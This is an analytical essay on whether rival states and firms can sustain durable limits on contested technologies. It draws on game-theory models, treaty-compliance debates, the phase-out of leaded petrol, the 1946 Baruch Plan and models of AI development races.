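# Can competing commercial and political interests sustain durable governance of contested technologies?

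## What durable governance means and how it can be judged

Durable governance of a contested technology is a set of limits that rivals keep obeying after the circumstances that led to the original bargain have changed. The rivals may be states, as with nuclear weapons, or companies, as with industrial chemicals. Most cases involve both, because companies build much of the technology and states write most of the rules. Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 because the new technology crossed borders. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that every major technology since then has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. Some of the resulting rules have held for decades, while others collapsed or survived because they required nobody to give anything up.

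A technology is contested when some parties gain money or power from its use or development and others want to limit it. Nuclear technology has been contested since the 1940s because the same materials can be used in reactors and bombs. Governance means the rules, formal or informal, that limit a technology, and whatever makes parties follow them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, is a formal example.

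Defection is breaking an agreed limit, openly or in secret, for one's own gain. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how Japan defected from the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and capped the size of warships, by building the cruiser *Atago* 20 percent larger than announced. Free riding is benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. It was a persistent problem in the agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions, where governments saw little reason to hold their own fleets to rules that other states were likely to break. Verification is checking that other parties keep the agreement. Nobody could easily measure how much oily ballast water a tanker captain discharged at sea, so in 1978 the International Maritime Organization began to require new tankers to have separate ballast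 tanks, which a port inspector can simply look for.

### Who gains and who loses from a limit

Firms can lose sales or have to spend money on compliance. A separate ballast tank, for example, takes up space that could have carried cargo. Firms can also gain if the limit applies to their competitors too. Governments give up some military or economic advantage in return for a more predictable rival. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article by a Harvard law professor and a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, US defence officials repeatedly told Congress during the Cold War that arms treaties with the Soviet Union helped them to plan.

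A government can benefit politically from writing the rules. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Röhrlich describes the proposal as partly an attempt to shape the new world order and to turn public attention away from the military uses of nuclear energy.

Scientists risk losing the freedom to publish and to pursue a line of research, but may accept that loss to avoid contributing to a disaster. Before any atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret. According to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), his success was limited or ambiguous at best. The public bears much of the harm if a dangerous technology spreads, and faces higher prices or missing products if a limit is stricter than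 necessary. It seldom takes part in negotiations and acts mostly through elections and campaign groups.

Each of these parties has internal disagreements. When the US State Department drafted the American position for the 1985 ozone convention, nine other bodies had to clear it, including the Department of Commerce, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. A state that looks like a single player from outside has often had to negotiate its position among its own agencies first.

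### Two situations that need different remedies

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed on a limit, and each must now decide whether to keep to it. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first and B's second, using illustrative numbers. The first table shows what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
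| A breaks the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a side that was certain the other would keep the limit would have the most to gain from breaking it.

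The second situation is the assurance game, or stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Assurance game | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks the limit | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only payoff that has changed is the one for breaking the limit alone, which is now 2 instead of 5. If B keeps the limit, A does best by keeping it too. But A would still break it if it feared that B would, because keeping it alone brings 0. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping the limit. On average, keeping it is then worth 3*p* to A, and breaking it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A keeps the limit when 3*p* is larger than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation compares 3*p* with 1 + 4*p*, so breaking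 the limit is better for A whatever the value of *p*.

In an assurance game the obstacle is doubt, which can be overcome by anything that raises *p*, such as inspections, advance notice, or a schedule on which both sides cut at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 3 on whoever breaks the limit alone turns the 5 into a 2, and the first table becomes the second. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can impose such a penalty themselves by withdrawing their own restraint. Inspection is useful in both games. In the assurance game a clean report itself eases the doubt, but in the prisoner's dilemma a report of cheating matters only if it leads to a response. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in the title of his 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

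In practice, it is hard to know which game states are playing. A government that would willingly keep a limit if others did can say the same things in negotiations as one that intends to exploit those who keep it. Downs and colleagues concede that what states really want is hard to observe, so they test the rival theories by their consequences instead.

### Years in force, compliance and depth

Judging durability requires counting the years a limit has been in force, checking compliance, and estimating depth, meaning how far the agreement changes what parties would otherwise have done. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An agreement that changes little can also stay in force for many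 years. Proposals made in 2026 to slow the growth of AI capabilities are too recent to judge by years in force.

Compliance is also more a matter of degree than it sounds. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a motorway speed limit, which still works even though American police accept average speeds perhaps ten miles an hour above it. Their hardest case is the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of national territory, facing outward. This one stood about seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The United States protested for years and tied the matter to further arms agreements, but it never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the installation. The treaty survived because neither side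 had broken its central bargain that neither would deploy a missile defence system.

Depth is the hardest of the measures to estimate because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude, but these can still distinguish some deep agreements from shallow ones. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985, close to what both sides already planned. START, signed in 1991, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent.

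### What good compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes, whom critics place in the "managerial school", assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They say statistics could neither prove nor refute this working assumption. Their reasons for it are that reassessing whether each promise is still worthwhile takes resources, that bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and that governments shape treaties to fit their interests before signing them. They also argue that wilful defiance seldom causes breaches.

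Some treaty breaches come from unclear language. The postwar trade agreement, the GATT, banned import quotas, so American lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States, and it was unclear whether this broke the rule. Other breaches come from incapacity. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Large social or economic changes also take time, so a country on its way to compliance may look like a violator at a given moment. The remedies are therefore better dispute procedures, money and expertise, and openness. Sanctions come last because they are costly and hard to organise.

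Downs and colleagues replied three years later. They accepted the main finding, that compliance is generally good and enforcement has had little to do with it, but denied that this shows how to make harder agreements work. They give the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras had switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they chose agreements that were easy to keep.

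In their tariff model, if each side would otherwise charge a 100 percent tariff, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes cite this figure in support of their view, but the two readings of it differ widely. It may show that the United States is law-abiding, or equally that the country seldom promised anything inconvenient.

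The historical record gives Downs and colleagues a good deal of support. They call the Washington Naval Treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and also the one with the most violations, and neither vague wording nor poverty explains violations such as oversized cruisers. In world trade, enforcement has grown as the rules have become steadily stricter. Members of the GATT authorised sanctions only once, whereas its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. The 1991 START treaty is a harder case for them because it made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so Cold War trends are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. This is fair, but it means much of their argument depends on an estimate that nobody can check.

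Both sides cite oil tanker regulation as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but actual discharges ranged from three to over thirty times the legal limit. A later rule requiring separate tanks brought compliance close to 100 percent, even though it cost owners money and reduced cargo space. Chayes and Chayes attribute the improvement to the new rule being easy for authorities to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Because the easily monitored rule and the credible penalty were introduced together, we can't tell from this case which one raised compliance. The case does count against relying on either one alone when cheating is very profitable.

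The managerial school's best reply is that a shallow agreement can be a first step and deepen over time. The 1985 ozone convention contained no substantive obligations, but two years later its members agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin this way. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that policymakers know something about penalties and have no known way to produce such changes on demand.

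### How far historical cases can be trusted

Only a handful of technologies have combined a risk of worldwide harm with large rewards for whoever ignored the limits, and in each case we can't observe what would have happened under different rules. Nobody knows, for example, how the Cold War would have gone without the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The surviving record also overrepresents successes, because a signed treaty leaves a text, a secretariat and annual reports, while a limit abandoned after early talks may leave no record. Successful cheating stays hidden too. One historian of the Washington Naval Treaty concluded that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

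Lessons from one technology may not apply to another. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw conclusions about AI. Critics of that comparison can point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the field, progress is faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Some researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control fissile material. Chips give off no radiation, however, and a thief can copy a finished AI model but not a warhead.

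Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The warning against offering rivals that kind of deal depends little on the technical details of nuclear weapons. Her sample is tilted, however, because it contains only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and writers who thought the comparison worthless had no reason to write one.

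*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, widens the comparison to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their rules, and partly because they differ so much. They differ in the resources a newcomer needs, in how far people agree about the risks, and in whether there is anything physical to control. AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment might suit an international structure like the nuclear one, while AI that is dangerous but widely accessible might suit rules closer to those for genetic engineering. Vermeer advises caution about the encryption model. Matching governance models to conditions in this way is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles,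 though it leaves open which conditions will hold.

Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome widely seen as bad that results from a breach of existing controls. By that definition the whaling quotas did not fail, since nobody breached them. His account of nuclear weapons again raises the problem of depth. President Kennedy expected that 15, 20 or 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Ten have ever acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, gave it up. How much of that gap the treaties explain depends on whether Kennedy's forecast was sound. The policies also had conflicting effects. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons while also creating many of the institutions that now slow it.

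## Why short-term incentives block agreement

Two rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma only once will both break the limit, but most rivals meet again. The same refiners sell petrol in the same towns year after year, and the same governments deal with each other for decades. If one party breaks a limit today, its rival may do the same later. Game theorists have worked out when that risk is enough to deter cheating.

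### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

Suppose A and B each keep the limit until the other breaks it, and never keep it again after that. In each period, a party gets T if it alone breaks the limit, R if both keep it and P if neither does. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes the year after.

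Keeping the limit for good is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a party gains in the period when it breaks the limit. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount it loses in every later period. The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section had T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping and breaking the limit are both worth 6. A party with a discount factor of 0.8 gets 15 from keeping the limit and 9 from breaking it, while a party with 0.4 gets 5 from keeping it and about 5.7 from breaking it.

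Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B is going to break the limit in every period, A gains nothing by holding back. With a discount factor of 0.8, A gets 4 if it starts with restraint against such a rival and 5 if it breaks the limit at once. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. To do better by starting with restraint, A needs only a greater than one in seven chance that B is following the same rule.

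Fear of retaliation seems to have done more than the written ban to limit the use of poison gas. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints part of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), which argues that fear of retaliation in kind deters states from breaking weapons bans, while the treaty mainly gives them a common rule to settle on. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but neither Japan nor Germany used gas against enemies who could retaliate with it.

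The result depends on demanding assumptions. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, lists three of them: the parties are patient, the game repeats forever, and each party sees what the other does. If both sides know that their dealings will stop after ten rounds, nobody can punish a breach in round ten, so both will break the limit then. Neither side then has a reason to comply in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end harms cooperation much less. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the dealings stop, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.81, still well above 0.5.

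Dasdan concludes that cooperation becomes unsustainable when these conditions fail, and that they do fail in AI development. The first claim is too strong as a general rule. For example, a delay in detecting a breach raises the threshold for cooperation by a calculable amount, without necessarily ruling it out.

### Breaches that go unseen

Suppose a party can break the limit for *k* periods before its rival finds out and retaliates. It then collects T for *k* periods instead of one, and P only afterwards. The condition becomes

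δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the same payoffs, the right-hand side is still 0.5. If *k* is 4, the discount factor must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84.

| Periods before retaliation | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Faster detection can save an agreement even if no party becomes more patient or less greedy. A party with a discount factor of 0.75 would break an agreed limit if it could go undetected for four periods, but keep it if it could go undetected for only two. Delays in responding to a breach weaken deterrence as much as delays in detecting it. An alliance that detects a breach after one year and then argues about it for three deters no better than one that takes four years to detect it and acts immediately.

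The argument so far assumes that retaliation hurts the party that broke the limit. Sometimes, though, a breach gives that party a lasting lead, because by the time its rival retaliates it has built a weapon or captured a market that the rival can't take back. Its payoff then never falls to P. Let L be its payoff in each period after the breach. If L is at least as large as R, breaking the limit is better at every discount factor, because the party gains at once and loses nothing later.

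If one side breaks the limit and the other doesn't respond while it still can, patience strengthens the incentive to break it. With L = 4, breaking the limit beats keeping it by 3 when the discount factor is 0.5 and by 11 when it is 0.9, because a patient party cares more about a lasting lead. Models of technology races start by assuming that the prize is a lead of this kind.

### Who decides and who organises

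The analysis so far treats each party as a single player with a single discount factor. But individuals make the decisions, and they may leave their posts before the consequences arrive. Suppose a minister gives next year a weight of 0.9 but has an even chance of still being in office, and cares little about what happens to a successor. Her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so she would break a limit that her country would gain from keeping.

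Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and companies listed in the United States report results every three months. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has reason to give little weight to a market collapse ten years away. Some institutions counter these short-term incentives. Civil servants, for example, outlast ministers and keep the rule-following habits that Chayes and Chayes describe.

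Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the people who would benefit from a limit often fail to get one. Suppose a rule would cost five producers $40 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $500 million a year and the producers would lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. But each producer would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would spend a weekend campaigning for $10. Free riding makes this worse, because people benefit from the rule whether or not they campaigned for it.

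Olson allowed for exceptions. A small group may act if one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, and a large one may hold together if it offers its members a separate benefit, as trade unions do with insurance. Even with these exceptions, his argument does not easily explain the American environmental laws of the 1970s, which Congress passed over the objections of some of the country's largest companies. One of those laws did more than any health campaign to end the use of leaded petrol.

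### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Knock, the uneven burning of fuel that costs an engine power, held back car design in the early 1920s. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped it. GM's researchers knew that ethanol also worked, but a blend had to be perhaps a tenth ethanol or more, and any distiller could make ethanol without paying GM. Oil companies disliked ethanol too, because every gallon of it replaced a gallon of petrol. A few grams of tetraethyl lead could treat a gallon of fuel, and GM could patent its use. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

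The danger to workers became obvious almost at once. In October 1924, five men died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with violent hallucinations. Workers also died at plants run by GM and DuPont. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline.

In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called company representatives, trade unionists and public health scientists to a conference in Washington, and Ethyl suspended its sales. The companies said the country needed the fuel and safer factories would deal with the problem. Critics such as Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons, feared that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The conference handed the question to a committee of experts, who had about seven months to answer it. They examined some 250 drivers, garage workers and other men, and reported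 in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further publicly funded research. Sales resumed that year, but the research did not follow.

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the lead and motor industries. For about forty years, it dominated American research on lead in the human body. Kehoe held that people could safely absorb ordinary amounts, and that those who wanted a ban had to prove harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their ancestors had. The difficulty was measuring the damage rather than detecting secret breaches, since everyone knew that refiners added lead to petrol. The damage went unmeasured for decades, and the firms that profited from the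 delay paid for most of the research.

Refiners had little reason to give up lead on their own. One that did would have had to sell a poorer fuel or pay more for refining, while its competitors carried on as before. The harm was spread thinly across everyone who breathed the air near roads, the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay unorganised.

The companies' interests divided after the Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent. Carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, which leaded fuel quickly ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded petrol at filling stations across the country. The Environmental Protection Agency made larger stations stock it from 1974, and most new American cars of the 1975 model year had converters. The agency also ordered refiners to reduce the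 lead in petrol for health reasons. Ethyl challenged the order in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in July 2021. As the market shrank, the remaining sellers of the lead additive kept pursuing orders. In 2010 Innospec, a chemical company that still made it, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to win orders.

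Lead disappeared from gasoline largely because the powerful car industry came to want it gone. The carmakers' interest changed when Congress, mainly worried about smog, regulated other pollutants. This set two concentrated interests, the carmakers and Ethyl, against each other, and nobody had to persuade Ethyl. The health evidence had made little difference while the two were allied, but it then helped regulators complete the phase-out.

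### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer began with a March report from a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the report as the most detailed American proposal of the period. The committee's technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use, while states operated power plants under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would get them all if the system collapsed.

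President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote parts of the proposal. He left mining and refining to private industry and added swift punishment for violators.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch's speech of 14 June, promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge once a system of control was working. Baruch argued that if only an international authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, seeing anyone else run one would be an unmistakable warning, which would shorten the delay between breach and detection. He also worried that there would be little time to respond. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb,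 but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left no time for a debate in the Security Council, where any of the five great powers could veto a penalty.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
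| When existing bombs go | After the control system is working | Within three months |
| Penalties | Immediate, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws |
| Veto over atomic matters | Removed | Kept |

Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and the state of its research while the United States went on making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the early stages with valuable information, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to play. American bomber crews could also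 have used the information to locate targets.

The Soviet plan would have exposed the United States just as badly by requiring it to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could check whether a Soviet programme existed. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, notes that Washington was rapidly disbanding its conventional forces and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) gave the common objection at the time, that the plan banned the weapons without setting up inspections at the same time. Gromyko replied that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to *Atomic Energy Control*, an August 1946 press report.

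Much of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have responded as they liked, including by going to war, and a veto would not have stopped them. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed this out. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was the central issue, which left him little room to compromise. The veto did have some value for Moscow. The United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the United Nations, so Soviet officials expected them to control any new authority as well.

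### Secrecy and the appeal of no agreement

American leaders also thought they could do well without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and would not have a bomb for many years. In December 1945 he claimed a secret Western purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy rules kept them from properly contesting Groves's view, and Truman adopted it. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

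Secrecy also confused American officers. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

This mistake changes the calculation. In the model, P is what a party gets when neither side restrains itself. If American officials expected that to mean decades of superiority, P was close to R, or even above it. With T = 5 and R = 3, raising P from 1 to 2.8 raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.91. If P reaches 3, no amount of patience is enough. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because they thought that having no agreement would leave the United States dominant for decades. The same officials seldom looked more than about ten years ahead.

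Domestic politics also gave American officials reasons to negotiate without much hope of an agreement. In surveys of September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb, though 90 percent expected other countries to build one soon. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 weakened support for a deal even among scientists. Some officials who backed the talks wanted credit for trying and expected Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed. Baruch followed the polls closely and worried about even very small changes in support for his plan.

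The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and that the talks stopped in November 1949.

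### Could better terms have saved it?

Many historians doubt that any wording of the Baruch Plan would have won Soviet agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2005), he was not going to accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. The best evidence comes from his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Molotov proposed that Moscow endorse permanent international control with special inspection bodies, because the Americans were criticising its silence. Stalin agreed two days later, and the bomb programme went on. Holloway sees no sign here that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later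 Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The opposite view starts from Baruch's changes to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leadership directly. Wu also faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

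It is hard to blame Baruch for the order of the steps because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the Acheson–Lilienthal report also put the handover of American bombs at the end and set no date for stopping production. Moscow's objection to the stages would have applied to both versions. Washington did once consider a looser sequence, in a State Department plan of December 1945 that allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous stage was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, Truman was angry and Byrnes had to put them back.

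Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined": several causes would each have been enough. They think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result, but that a much larger difference might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Nobody tested a serious offer of simultaneous steps, so the claim that Stalin would have refused one is an inference, though the cables and the crash programme support it strongly.

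The order of the steps mattered mainly because no order could have been fair. The United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had only its secrets, so whichever went first would give up its main protection and have to trust the other to follow. Better drafting could have made the American offer less one-sided but could not have removed that imbalance. The two governments first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in May 1972, when each already had enough to destroy the other.

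## When a shared danger restrains rivals

An accident with some technologies would ruin whoever caused it and every competitor. This shared danger can restrain rivals even when nobody has the power to punish a breach. The makers of leaded petrol faced no such danger, and they harmed the public for decades and kept the profits.

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows how a shared danger can restrain rivals. In that example, a party got 5 for breaking the limit alone, 3 if both kept it and 1 if both broke it. Suppose that any breach now carries a 60 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both parties with nothing. Breaking the limit alone is then worth 40 percent of 5, or 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. A party that expects its rival to keep the limit therefore does better by keeping it too, which makes the dilemma an assurance game. Each party still needs some confidence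 in the other, but a 29 percent chance that the rival will keep the limit is enough. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that climate agreements can work this way. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, the danger itself gives countries enough reason to keep the treaty.

The danger has to be large, though. If the chance of disaster is only 20 percent, breaking the limit alone is still worth 4, and the dilemma remains.

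Fear of a shared disaster did not stop the first atomic test. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the physicists kept worrying until the test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, although Germany surrendered before the test.

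### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

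Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

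safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

with a maximum of 1. With two teams, each would have won anyway half the time, so it often pays for its own carelessness. With five teams it would have won anyway only one time in five, but cutting corners helps it just as much as before. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
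|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger also rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

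Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Public information can also be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

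### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up for two states but let the weaker state win sometimes. How often depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and more than 99 percent at 10.

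Races that depend more on luck are usually safer, because neglecting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning only slightly. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if the gap between them is large, and cut safety sharply if it is small. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead determines who wins, is above 6. The earlier warning against openness therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

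Their best historical illustration is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

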